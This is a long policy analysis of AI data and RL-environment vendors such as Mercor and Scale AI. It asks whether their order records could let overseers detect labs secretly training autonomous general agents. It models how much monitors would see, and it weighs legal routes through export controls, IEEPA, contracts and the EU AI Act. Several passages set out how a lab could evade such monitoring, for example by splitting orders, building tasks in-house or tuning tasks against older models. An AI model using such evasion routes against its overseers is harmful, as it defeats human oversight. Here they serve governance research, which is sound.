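Foody also described a legal environment that Mercor has published. Lawyers from large firms wrote up a scenario from a project they had worked on, then outlined the emails, messages and files it would have produced. Mercor loaded the documents into clones of Google's office programs. In one task, the model must search the documents to work out an oil tanker company's maximum legal liability, and a rubric scores the answer. An overseer who read an order for an environment like this would know the field, the programs and the standard of work the client wanted.

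| Part of the order | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Corporate law, or fixing bugs | The work the client wants its model to do better |
| Tools | Email, a browser and a customer database in one environment | Whether the model will have to act across programs |
| Task length | 50 to 100 tool calls | How long the model will have to work alone |
| Grader design | Points for the final result, or for stopping to ask a person | The behaviour the client wants to reward |
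| Volume | A few hundred tasks, or tens of thousands | Whether the client is testing a model or training one |
| Exclusivity | A custom order, or a product from a catalogue | How much the client wants to hide from rivals |
| Follow-up requests | More tasks of a kind the model still fails | The model's current weaknesses |

The size of an order helps a vendor tell whether a client wants tasks for training or testing. In *How bad data teaches models to write*, Mechanize co-founder Ege Erdil explains that a typical RL run uses each task only a couple of times, because a model trained on too little variety doesn't learn skills it can apply elsewhere. Labs are also willing to pay more per test case than per training task. An order for a few hundred expensive tasks could therefore be for a test, while an order for thousands of varied ones is probably for training.

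Foody said that certain frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. It's hard to see why a lab would need 600,000 new test cases a year. But the number may be too high. At the $2,000 per task he gave as an example, one such lab would pay $100 million a month, while Mercor's entire run rate in June was about $167 million a month. Either most of the tasks cost far less, or very few labs buy that many.

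Follow-up requests show how the client's model is progressing. Foody said that Mercor often works backwards from the client's goal, such as leading a particular benchmark, to the number of tasks and the price. It then has the client's model attempt a task ten times and checks that the scores match a human reviewer's judgement. Mercor prefers tasks that the model solves once or twice in 16 tries. If the client's model later solved similar tasks 11 times in 16, Mercor would have a dated record of the improvement.

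A client could avoid creating that record by having the vendor tune the tasks against a model already on the market. The vendor would then learn which tasks were difficult for the older model, but nothing about the new one.

A vendor learns the most about a client's plans from custom orders, but that knowledge may be spread across several employees. Foody said that Mercor's teams for its most important customers are siloed and work for only one client, so an overseer would need to see the company's central records instead of relying on any one employee. A vendor learns much less from clients who hire experts by the hour and organise the work themselves, which Foody says is now a small part of Mercor's business. It might know only, for example, that it had supplied 40 accountants for six weeks.

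### What the lab keeps to itself

The vendor usually can't tell whether a client will use a product for training or for testing. Foody said the graders in Mercor's environments can be used for either. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, a sales catalogue, offers environments that "train and test" agents. In Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*, Ali Ansari, the founder of micro1, says model companies need the mess of real workplaces to "accurately test models". The same article describes micro1's simulated company as a place for agents to learn.

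In a talk covered by AI Engineer, Brown, who wrote the Verifiers software library for building environments, explained why one product has so many uses. An environment sets up situations and a way to measure the model's answers, he said, so it can produce new training data as it runs. The client can decide what to do with the scored attempts long after the vendor has delivered the environment.

Some buyers don't train a model. According to Gradient, an investor in young AI companies, businesses can use an environment to test different standing instructions for a model and keep the ones that score best, without changing the model's weights.

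Uncertainty about use matters less to an overseer than it seems. One startup employee estimated that requests for RL are 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarking. If so, 91% to 95% of those requests are for training. The founder who couldn't say how his customers used his environments was unsure whether they used them for RL or for finished examples, and both can produce an agent.

The difficulty of telling testing from training matters more when the tasks are dangerous. Scale AI sells penetration-testing tasks to "qualified organizations" so that safety teams can measure a model's hacking ability before release. A lab could also use the same tasks in RL to make its model better at hacking. If an overseer treated every such order as a warning sign, it would penalise labs for running safety tests.

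Vendors also don't know how much computing a lab will spend on their tasks. Foody described a run in which Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, on 1,800 tasks with about $500,000 of computing, or roughly $280 per task. At Mechanize's figure of $2,400 per task, the computing would cost $4.3 million. A vendor that ships its environment in a container, as Turing does, has no obvious way to tell how much computing the lab used, or whether it ran the environment at all. If the vendor hosted the environment, it could log how many attempts the model made.

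A vendor also cannot be sure which models its work ends up in. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI combines data from its various programs and uses it in mid-training, a stage of further text prediction before RL. Tasks ordered for a shopping agent could therefore also improve a model that the vendor has never heard of. Kourabi and Patel also report that OpenAI processes contractors' data on its own private platform, Feather, so OpenAI may hold a fuller record of the work than the firms that supplied the workers.

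Most importantly, a vendor doesn't know what its client buys elsewhere. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, most of them startups with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. OpenAI buys from a smaller group. At Google DeepMind, researchers on different teams place their own orders, so even a vendor with several Google contracts may not know how they fit together.

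Dagher would require vendors to establish what their data will be used to train, but on most points they could only ask the client and repeat its answer.

### Why the same tasks suit a tool and a general agent

A spreadsheet assistant and a general agent can learn from the same tasks because both have to find the right file, plan several steps, use a program, and notice and fix errors. Much of the difference between them comes after training, when the developer makes decisions that don't appear in its order to the vendor, such as which programs the model can open, how long it may run and whether a person has to approve its actions.

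Training in one field can also improve a model in others. Mercor's training run raised GLM 4.7's score on corporate law tasks from 4.7% to 26.6%. Foody said the training also carried over well to GDPval, a test covering 44 occupations, and to an older Mercor benchmark with no simulated files. He was promoting Mercor's data and gave no figures for those two tests. If he is right, though, the subject of an order doesn't limit what the model will learn.

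A lab can also build a general agent from narrow orders. Mechanize makes simulated offices with email, Slack, code editors and browsers, and its founders hope to automate almost everything people do on a computer, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. But a firm that wanted only a coding assistant could reasonably buy the same office, since programmers also read email and answer messages. ChinaTalk describes a similar problem in coding and biology, calling the line between acceptable and dangerous environments "hazy".

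Some features of an order should still change an overseer's estimate. An order looks more like general-agent training if the tasks run for days, cross many programs, span unrelated professions or involve doing AI research. Simulated colleagues are another sign, because an agent that can negotiate with people for what it needs can work longer without a supervisor. Breadth matters too. One clone of a food delivery site could be for almost anything, but Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of site clones for ChatGPT Agent. At about $20,000 each, 300 would cost $6 million, and it's hard to think of a narrow tool that would need them.

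Short tasks in one field, built around the client's own software, suggest that the client is developing a supervised assistant rather than an autonomous agent. So do graders that reward a model for checking with someone. Scale AI sells a dataset that teaches agents to spot missing information and ask a question before acting, which is useful for a supervised assistant. A lab training an autonomous agent might buy it too, so the purchase is only weak evidence of the client's plans.

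Suppose, as a made-up example, that 5 of 100 labs are secretly training a banned agent, and 4 of those 5 order long tasks that cross several programs. If 20% of the other 95 labs order similar tasks for permitted products, that adds 19 labs. An overseer who knew only that a lab had placed such an order would put the chance that the lab has a banned project at 4 in 23, or 17%, up from 5%. That is enough to justify questioning the lab, but far from enough to accuse it.

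The signal also weakens as the market changes. Foody said that agents mostly don't yet train on work lasting more than ten hours, and that the industry needs tasks that take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. An order for tasks that long would stand out today. If half of the permitted labs placed one, the chance that such an order pointed to a banned project in the example would fall to about 8%, so an overseer would have to keep revising its list of warning signs.

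### How much of a lab's training a monitor would see

Even a vendor that interprets every order correctly sees only the orders it receives. Its client's coverage depends on two quantities. Let h be the share that the lab builds in-house, and s the monitored vendors' share of what it buys outside. Then:

coverage = (1 − h) × s

Suppose h is 0.5 and s is 0.75. These values are invented, though 0.75 matches Dagher's figure for the four largest vendors. Of every 100 tasks, the lab makes 50 itself and buys 50, and monitored vendors supply 37.5 of the 50 it buys, so coverage is 0.375.

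If the lab gets its tasks in ten batches and chooses a source for each at random in these proportions, the monitor has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.625¹⁰) of seeing at least one batch. It would see none if the lab deliberately avoided the monitored vendors.

The next table keeps h at 0.5 and changes how concentrated the market is.

| Monitored vendors' share of outside purchases | Coverage of a careless buyer | Chance of seeing at least one of its ten batches | Chance of seeing a buyer that avoids them |
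|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 40% | 0% |
| 30% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 99% | 0% |
| 95% | 47.5% | 99.8% | 0% |

Concentration among vendors therefore helps a monitor catch careless buyers far more than determined ones. It makes monitoring harder to evade, because a lab that avoids the biggest vendors has fewer experts to draw on and may get worse tasks. But a small project might not need those vendors, and even a monitor that covered every vendor would miss a lab that made all its data and environments itself.

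A monitor that sees a batch may also fail to recognise what it is for. If a monitor recognised only 30% of the suspicious batches it saw, each batch would have an 11.25% chance of raising an alarm, and the chance of at least one alarm in ten batches would drop from 99% to about 70%. With a 10% recognition rate, it would be 32%. These figures assume that the batches are independent, but a monitor that misreads a lab's first order will probably misread similar ones, so the real chances would be lower.

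Coverage may vary by type of task. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that labs build tasks in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and partly because they already have expertise in areas such as AI research. An overseer would most want to see those tasks. If a lab made 90% of its AI research tasks itself, an overseer monitoring three-quarters of its outside purchases would see only 7.5% of its AI research tasks. The overseer might see the lab's spreadsheet tasks much more easily, but would learn much less from them.

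A cautious lab could also split its orders, buying ordinary coding and office tasks from Surge or Mercor, as its competitors do, and getting anything revealing from a small firm or its own staff. The monitor would then see what looked like a normal customer and might stop looking, which could be worse than seeing nothing.

### Pooling several vendors' reports

The 37.5% coverage figure assumes that someone combines the reports from all the monitored vendors. If four equal vendors made up the 75%, each would receive only about 9% of the lab's batches. An overseer needs at least two batches to notice a pattern that no single order shows. A given vendor would have a 24% chance of seeing two or more of the ten batches, compared with 94% for the four together.

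Kourabi and Patel describe how labs can combine clones of separate programs, such as Slack, a browser and a code editor, into one realistic software job. If a lab bought the three clones from different startups, each startup would know only that it had sold one clone. An overseer with reports from all three startups would see that the lab was building a simulated workplace. They also think Anthropic requires its vendors to use particular technical frameworks in most domains. If other labs do the same, a shared specification could help an overseer match orders placed with different vendors to one buyer.

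Pooled reports could also link orders that different teams at Google DeepMind placed separately, or reveal that a client had told one vendor it was testing a model and another that it was training one. If dated, they would show whether a lab was ordering longer tasks and a broader range of them across all its suppliers. A single vendor would find this hard to judge, because a client that stops ordering long tasks from it may have found a better supplier.

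They would not show which model the lab was training, how much computing it was using or what it had made in-house. If every vendor misunderstood the purpose of its order in the same way, the overseer would receive the same mistake from each of them.

Pooling would also create a sensitive file listing the weaknesses of every major lab's models. Google and others feared that Meta's stake in Scale would reveal their research priorities, and Hovde warns that foreign investors in a vendor could obtain labs' trade secrets. Vendors could reduce the risk by reporting only the domain, the programs involved, the typical task length, the number of tasks and the date, not the tasks themselves. Those details would still be enough to identify the lab that bought three clones from three startups.

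## How oversight could be attached to vendors

The fourth condition for a chokepoint is that a monitor can reach the sellers through law, contract or voluntary cooperation. No American law requires vendors to file reports that an overseer could pool. The means of reaching vendors are mostly still proposals. Most of these respond to American vendors' sales to Chinese labs and aim to keep data out of China. An overseer trying to detect agent training could borrow parts of them, but most of the powers involved don't cover an American lab buying from an American vendor.

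### The Commerce Department

Hovde wants the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, to track the data annotation industry worldwide. BIS would build relationships with American vendors, learn what they do abroad, teach them the export rules and assess whether their software needs new controls.

This proposal comes closest to monitoring vendors for its own sake, but their cooperation would be mostly voluntary. Hovde concedes that much of their work abroad is "outside of BIS authority". Some datasets might contain technical know-how that is already under export control, and the software that vendors sell alongside their data might also be controlled, but graded legal memos probably wouldn't be. Mercor could therefore meet BIS officials twice a year without mentioning its largest contract.

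Two of Hovde's other suggestions rest on firmer legal powers. One is to require foreign investors in American annotation companies to file with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign stakes in American companies. The reviewers would consider whether the vendor works with companies training cutting-edge models, so they would have to find out who its clients are. The rule would have covered the Malaysian fund that led Turing's 2025 funding round, but not Meta's deal with Scale AI, which alarmed clients most, because Meta is an American company.

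The other power lets Commerce stop American companies from using technology and services that foreign adversaries control. Hovde would use it against a vendor that might slip faulty examples into an American lab's training data. To enforce it, Commerce would have to ask labs which foreign vendors they use, but it wouldn't need to ask about American ones.

Hovde also warns that if vendors under a rival government's control outcompeted American ones, the United States would lose "visibility into" one of the main ingredients of advanced models. Vendors' workforces are already spread across countries. Sapien, for example, has its headquarters in San Francisco and employs labellers around the world, particularly in China. Strict US rules could push orders towards firms that BIS can't question.

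The Commerce Department can move quickly when it deals with one firm. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers. A vendor with 100 clients could comply with such an order far more easily. But American labs employ many foreign researchers, and an order with the same wording would stop those researchers from using the environments their employers had bought.

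The Commerce Department also has some control over services. It has restricted Americans' work for Chinese and Russian military intelligence since 2021, IANS reported in August 2026. Congress authorized similar limits on work for civilian intelligence agencies in 2022, but no administration has finished the rules. In August 2026, a bipartisan group of lawmakers asked for those rules and proposed that foreign surveillance companies give their American suppliers sworn declarations about who their own clients are.

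A sworn declaration would suit data vendors too. If a lab swore that it was building a translation tool and then used the tasks to train a general agent, it could be punished for lying without anyone having to prove that the vendor knew, although the declaration wouldn't help anyone detect the lie.

### Extending the Data Security Program

Dagher looks instead to the Justice Department, whose Data Security Program already stops companies from selling Americans' personal data in bulk to China. The program rests on a February 2024 executive order that President Biden issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict dealings with foreign parties after declaring an emergency. A broker that sells bulk location or genetic data to a Chinese company faces civil and criminal penalties. The rule excludes data that "does not relate to an individual",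 so it does not cover a clone of a spreadsheet program and its tasks.

Dagher's remedy has four steps.

1. The president declares that supplying AI development services to China and other "countries of concern" is a national emergency, and orders the Justice Department to write a new rule.
2. The rule lists the services it covers, from expert-written reasoning to RL environments, and the Chinese developers it covers. Agencies keep both lists up to date.
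3. Vendors may not sell directly to a listed developer.
4. Before selling to anyone else, a vendor has to establish who owns the buyer and what the data will train. It is liable if it ignores obvious signs.

The identity check in the fourth step would help with clients who buy through a subsidiary or reseller, but an overseer who knows who placed an order still has to work out what the order means.

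Dagher argues that enforcement is manageable because vendors have so few customers, while an AI company has to check millions of users. Anthropic's experience in June supports the comparison, and even Mercor has only a little over 100 customers. But having few customers makes checks easier to carry out, not necessarily accurate. A vendor would recognise Alibaba without an identity check, but an unknown company in a third country that has a plausible website and orders $2 million of office tasks would be harder to vet.

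Dagher's point about the small number of sellers is weaker. His rule would apply to every American vendor, so the Justice Department would have to supervise the dozens that ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* counts, not just the four firms that he says hold most of the market.

Whistleblowers could make up for some of that. Dagher notes that existing law pays people who report IEEPA violations 10% to 30% of the penalty, from a $300 million pool, so a $20 million penalty would bring a reward of $2 million to $6 million. He thinks this is especially powerful in an industry whose leading firms each employ tens of thousands of contractors. Most of those contractors would have little to report, because Mercor, for one, doesn't tell them whose model they are training. The few dozen account managers and salespeople who deal with clients are the ones who would have useful information.

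The proposal also doesn't clearly address ready-made products. To survive a free-speech challenge, Dagher would cover data sold as a service and made to the customer's specification, but not open-source environments or public datasets. Much of the trade with China reportedly consists of products that vendors have already made for American labs, which are neither made to a new specification nor open to the public. Exempting these products would let Chinese labs keep buying what their rivals had tested, while covering them would take away part of Dagher's answer to the free-speech objection.

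### Conditions on federal contracts

Representative Michael McCaul would use federal contracts as leverage over vendors. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) quotes him as saying that a firm that wants federal business "should not also be helping a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company build better AI". That wording covers Tencent, which disputes the designation, but not a Chinese lab that the Pentagon hasn't listed.

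Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, the advocacy group that repeated the Forbes estimate of Chinese spending, asks for less. According to Townhall, it wants contractors doing sensitive AI work to disclose their Chinese buyers and face extra scrutiny, and it supports targeted limits on sales that would exempt public research and open academic datasets. Its main example of such a contractor is Surge AI, which has helped the Air Force build a system for searching and summarizing intelligence reports and has labelled data for the Army.

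Congress has gone less far than either. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese AI models. They found that "American firms are helping supply the data that trains PRC models" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). But the committees requested documents only from Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding-software maker Anysphere, which use Chinese models and are not data vendors.

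The report's 12 recommendations reflect that focus. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). This differs from barring vendors with Chinese clients. On training data sales, the chairmen asked only for closer examination, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. None of the recommendations had become law.

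The committee chairmen's proposed "AI bill of materials", a record of the models and components inside a product, could be adapted for monitoring. If it also named the firms that supplied training tasks, any lab selling to the government would have to identify its vendors. The committees could also ask Surge and Mercor now for the kinds of records and written answers they have obtained from other companies, with a subpoena as a last resort. That would produce a fuller client list than any leak so far, but it would be a one-time disclosure and out of date by the next year.

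The pressure a contract condition puts on a vendor depends on what the vendor would lose by accepting it. Scale AI, which has already turned ByteDance away, could accept McCaul's terms at little cost. AfterQuery, which reportedly gets about half its revenue from China, would probably give up federal work rather than accept them.

The White House has been considering a lighter approach. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a plan to require companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Officials hoped to discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The same requirement would work for vendors with Chinese clients, but nobody in the administration has proposed that, and it was unclear whether the original plan was gaining support.

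### What labs already have to disclose

The European Union and California place disclosure requirements on the developers that buy data. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template has separate entries for public datasets, scraped websites, users' data, synthetic data and private datasets obtained from third parties. A lab can describe a private dataset in general terms if the dataset isn't publicly known, so it doesn't have to name vendors such as Surge or Mercor.

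California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and roughly how many data points the datasets contain. A vendor could count as a source, but a lab often owns the work it commissions and could list itself as the owner instead.

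Both laws mainly address concerns about copyright and privacy, and they fit RL badly. A lab could argue that an environment is software rather than training data, since the model produces the data by running in it. Labs also publish both summaries when a product reaches the public, which is too late for an overseer who wants to know what a lab is training now. The summaries don't cover agents that a lab uses only internally.

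The EU requires developers to keep technical documentation on the type and provenance of their training data and how they obtained it, and to give this to the Commission's AI Office on request. The office could ask Google which firms supplied its agent tasks. If vendors also filed reports, inspectors could compare the two sets of records and ask about any name missing from either.

### From denying data to detecting agents

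A ban on sales to Chinese labs would make it harder to monitor those labs through American vendors. If the ban works, the labs stop ordering and the vendors' records no longer cover them. An overseer who wanted to know whether Tencent was training self-improving agents would be better off if Tencent kept buying and the vendor kept reporting.

Detection also depends on monitoring domestic sales, but IEEPA and export controls exist to deal with foreign threats. Dagher would have vendors establish the purpose of every sale to an unlisted buyer, which taken literally includes sales to OpenAI. The Justice Department could inspect those files to find out whether a buyer was secretly Chinese, but it would struggle to use a foreign-emergency law to collect information on why one American company placed orders with another.

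| Arrangement | Power behind it | What an overseer would learn | Would it cover an American lab's orders from an American vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS contacts with vendors | Mostly voluntary | Overseas operations; whatever else vendors offer | Only if the vendor volunteers them |
| Foreign-investment review | Existing law, with wider filing duties | A vendor's investors and main clients | Only when a foreign investor buys in |
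| Extended Data Security Program | IEEPA, after a new order | Buyers' owners and stated purposes | Files might exist, but collecting them would be hard to justify |
| Federal contract terms | Government purchasing | Whatever the contract asks for | Yes, at vendors that want federal work |
| Congressional inquiry | Committee requests and subpoenas | Client lists and contracts, once | Yes |
| EU documentation duty | AI Act | Origin of the data, from the lab | Yes, for models on the EU market |
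| Reporting statute | New law | Regular reports on large orders | Yes |

Contract terms are the quickest way to cover domestic orders without a new law. The government could ask its vendors to report large orders for agent tasks from any client. But if OpenAI and Anthropic objected, a vendor that depends on them as much as Mercor does would have good commercial reasons to give up government contracts.

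A reporting statute would avoid that problem by binding every vendor. A report could name the client and outline the order without including the tasks. The workload would be manageable. If Mercor's $3 billion run rate came entirely from $1 million contracts, it would file 3,000 reports a year, or about 12 per working day. The reporting threshold should count all of a client's orders over a year, so that a lab couldn't avoid it by splitting a large order into small ones.

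President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a precedent for collecting such reports from American companies. It used the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supplies for national defense, to make developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could impose a similar requirement on vendors by executive order, but the next president could cancel it just as easily.

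Any of these systems would also need a rule restricting what labs can train. No American law forbids training an autonomous general agent, so an overseer who detected such training today would have no legal grounds to stop it. IEEPA's whistleblower rewards wouldn't apply either, since they are only for reports of violations.

### What studies of verification say about suppliers

Research on how governments could check compliance with AI agreements has concentrated on chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips aren't being used for a very large training run, and confirming that a country is testing the model it claims to be testing. They prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is "narrow and amenable to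 monitoring". Dagher makes a similar argument about data vendors, but the study's executive summary doesn't mention them.

The omission follows from Scher and Thiergart's use of pre-training compute as a proxy for danger. Inspectors enforcing a limit on pre-training have little reason to ask who wrote the tasks for a later stage. Scher and Thiergart do say that international coordination may have to turn to post-training in future. Vendors' records would then become much more relevant, because vendors make their products for post-training.

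Vendor records could help with "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have been doing and a verifier checks it by re-running some of the work. The aim is to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The method's weak point is sorting the work into types, especially when a country is trying to deceive the verifier. If a lab's register listed six weeks of RL on customer-service chat, but three vendors had recorded delivering it 4,000 tasks set in simulated software companies, the verifier would know to re-run that entry first.

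Scher and Thiergart also rate interviews and whistleblower programs as likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims. Vendors' staff are obvious people to include, since they know what the lab asked for and don't work for the lab.

The second study, Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), proposes six layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programs. None of the six involves data suppliers. The design targets projects that use thousands of advanced chips, and a government with the resources for such a project might also be able to make its own tasks.

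Both studies assume that the cheater may be a state. Vendor monitoring suits the smaller problem of cheating by a company in a cooperating country, because such a company has to buy on the open market and can't order its suppliers to keep quiet.

### Vendors compared with chip makers

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that chips are a good place to regulate AI because they are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a few firms control their supply. It contrasts chips with data, which is easy to copy and share. Vendors meet these criteria better than data in general does, because they also sell continuing work, but they fall short of chip makers on all four.

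A vendor's work is harder to detect than a large training run. Such a run needs thousands of chips in a building with an unusual power supply, so an overseer can find it without the owner's help. A vendor's product is a file. The work behind it leaves traces in contracts, payments and the memories of hundreds of contractors, but an overseer needs someone's cooperation to see any of them.

Chips and environments are closer on excludability, the ability to keep someone from using a thing. A chip maker can refuse to sell, and a chip can be in only one data centre at a time. A vendor can also refuse new custom work, which matters because labs come back for more tasks as their models improve. But it can't take back a container it has already shipped, and the buyer can copy that container. If the environment runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can cut off access. Chip controls have recently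 moved toward restricting access too. A Commerce rule of 16 November 2026 blocks Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

The largest gap is that regulators have no standard unit for measuring tasks. With computing, they can count chips, look up their performance and limit the total used in a training run. By contrast, one vendor might deliver 50,000 coding puzzles that each take a model a minute, and another might deliver 500 simulated projects that each take it a day. The second order is more worrying, though it contains a hundredth as many tasks. A limit in dollars would work slightly better, since long tasks cost more, but prices also rise with exclusivity.

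The market for AI chips is far more concentrated than the market for training data and environments. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. A rival would need years and tens of billions of dollars. By contrast, micro1 became a large data vendor in about four years with little outside capital.

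Chip makers' sales records give almost no evidence of what the chips will be used for. A vendor's record of an order for week-long office tasks gives some evidence of purpose, though not enough to settle the matter. An overseer with both could use chip records to find training runs and vendors' reports to choose which runs to inspect. An overseer that could have only one should choose chip records.

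### Objections and replies

Labs' first objection would be confidentiality. A legal duty to report would override the secrecy terms in vendors' contracts, but the fear of leaks is harder to address. Scher and Thiergart describe ways of checking a chip's work without revealing its contents, though something simpler might be enough here. An independent body could hold the reports and tell the government only when a client's orders exceeded set thresholds for length and breadth. This would require the government to trust the body's judgement and the labs to trust its security.

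The free-speech objection is that training data consists of writing and code, which the First Amendment protects. The Berman Amendment more narrowly exempts "informational materials" from control under IEEPA. Dagher replies that his rule would regulate a service performed for one customer, not the circulation of information, and that the existing ban on bulk sales of personal data rests on the same distinction. This reply is convincing for custom orders but less so for off-the-shelf products. Congress could avoid the Berman Amendment by passing a separate statute, but the First Amendment would still apply.

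Monitoring is easier to defend in court than a ban, because a vendor that reports an order can still fill it. Courts have generally been more willing to let governments require factual reports from businesses than to let them suppress speech. A vendor could still argue that the government was compelling it to speak, or that customers would stop commissioning lawful work if officials read their orders.

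A third objection comes from China. The Global Times, a state newspaper, argued in response to McCaul that the two countries' data industries complement each other, since American firms sell expert work and Chinese firms sell cheap, large-scale labelling. It warned that if Washington uses contracts to dictate whom companies may serve, foreign partners will conclude that American suppliers are unreliable. The Hindustan Times reported that China's embassy in Washington made a similar complaint about politicizing trade in response to the plan for disclosing Chinese models.

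The point about reliability has some merit, and it would matter to a vendor with half its revenue in China. But Beijing is considering its own controls. Dagher cites reports that China's commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, about restricting transfers of their key training data out of the country. That makes it hard for China to argue that training data is an ordinary product.

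A reporting rule that applied equally to OpenAI and Alibaba would be easier to defend against a charge of discrimination than a ban on Chinese buyers. It would also give the American government a detailed record of Chinese companies' weaknesses, which Beijing would have good reason to treat as intelligence gathering. Chinese labs could respond by moving their orders to Chinese data companies, whose records an American overseer has no power to demand.

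## How far buyers can do without the large vendors

The fifth condition for a chokepoint is that buyers cannot easily do without the sellers. An American reporting rule would test this condition if it sent Chinese labs to Chinese suppliers. The condition also applies to buyers such as OpenAI and Google. Labs have already moved away from one large vendor within months. Replacing all the large vendors at once would be much harder, though less so for coding than for law or medicine.

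### Barriers to entry

Dagher argues that switching away from the leading vendors costs too much, because they have learned from years of repeat orders. Much of what they have learned seems to be how to manage experts. One founder told Barber and Denain that his company could earn more only if it found a way to make more tasks without lowering their quality. A neolab researcher said it was hard to find people to oversee contractors, who need motivating and might be pasting in a model's answers.

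A founder told Barber and Denain that the main thing large vendors offer is that "they have the guys". By July 2026 Mercor had about 400 full-time staff and was paying its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business. Dagher describes one evaluation suite for which Mercor assembled 256 professionals, including former consultants, bankers and lawyers, who spent five to ten days each building simulated firms, or 1,280 to 2,560 days of work in total. A lab could organise such a project itself, but it would have to find the people first.

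Mercor's rise is the best evidence against Dagher's view. Foody says it grew from $1 million to $3 billion in annualized revenue in 27 months. Older vendors knew how to run crowds of ordinary workers, but that experience helped them little once labs wanted bankers and doctors. Mercor's experience could prove just as little help if labs' needs change again.

Scale AI's clients also moved away quickly after Meta bought its stake, but some may not have left completely. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) described Scale in February as a company that helps DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models. If that description was current, Google had reduced its orders but kept some work there.

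Google and OpenAI could also leave Scale more easily than a lab with a single supplier could have, because they were already buying from other vendors, including large ones. Their departures show that labs can do without Scale, but they are much weaker evidence about whether labs could do without Scale, Surge, Mercor, Turing and Handshake together.

### Building in-house

Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team to rely less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake, and that xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" since it launched.

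Labs have a clear financial reason to replace vendors with in-house teams. Mercor keeps about a third of what its clients pay, so a lab that spends $100 million a year there could save at most about $33 million by hiring the same experts directly, minus the cost of its own recruiters and reviewers. The potential saving grows with the size of the bill, but much of the cost of setting up a team is fixed, so the biggest buyers have the most to gain from building in-house. These are also the buyers an overseer would most want to watch.

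Labs also own material that no vendor can sell them. Google runs Sheets, Docs and Maps, so it doesn't need clones of them, and it can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Kourabi and Patel think internal politics has slowed Google's use of this advantage. Meta has begun recording its employees at work. AI Central's *Altering the Deal* describes a program, disclosed in an internal memo in April 2026, that captures keystrokes, mouse movements and periodic screenshots across hundreds of websites and applications. Employees in the United States can't opt out.

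Recordings like Meta's mostly show how people at a technology company work, so they leave gaps in other professions. 虎嗅 reports that model companies can hardly cover finance, law, medicine and science with their own teams. People familiar with DeepSeek told the outlet that nine in ten of its researchers do work related to data, but DeepSeek has also created jobs dedicated to buying outside data.

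Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, might be the exception, a leading lab that manages almost without vendors. A data supplier told 虎嗅 that Moonshot rarely buys from outside vendors. Yet SemiAnalysis credited Surge's environments with much of the improvement in Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot may have stopped buying since 2025, or the Chinese supplier may not know about its American orders.

Labs can do part of the work in-house. seanzcai, in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, writes that some labs keep their own environments and ask vendors only for tool calls, rubrics and reasoning that fit the lab's specification. Such a lab still depends on outside experts, but its vendor learns less than one that builds the whole simulated workplace.

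### Smaller vendors

Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies selling RL environments, while Wing estimates about 20. Anthropic is often these companies' first customer, and it sometimes gives them exclusive contracts and tips on building environments. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic wants many vendors so that environments become a commodity and prices fall. Investors also help lower prices, because startups can use their money to sell below cost.

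Anthropic, one of the largest buyers, is therefore already spreading its orders across vendors to save money, even though no monitoring gives it a reason to. This takes extra management, which Anthropic has tried to reduce with a common platform for dealing with its vendors.

A small firm can replace a large vendor for a website clone or a set of coding problems, but it would struggle with an order for thousands of expert tasks across ten professions. Quality is also uneven. A lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that sellers let a model write the clone and don't check it properly.

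Wing expects simple clones to become commodities quickly and a few leading vendors to supply the long tasks that span several programs. If so, small vendors will remain adequate substitutes mainly for simple work, from which an overseer can learn the least about a lab's plans.

### Tasks written by models

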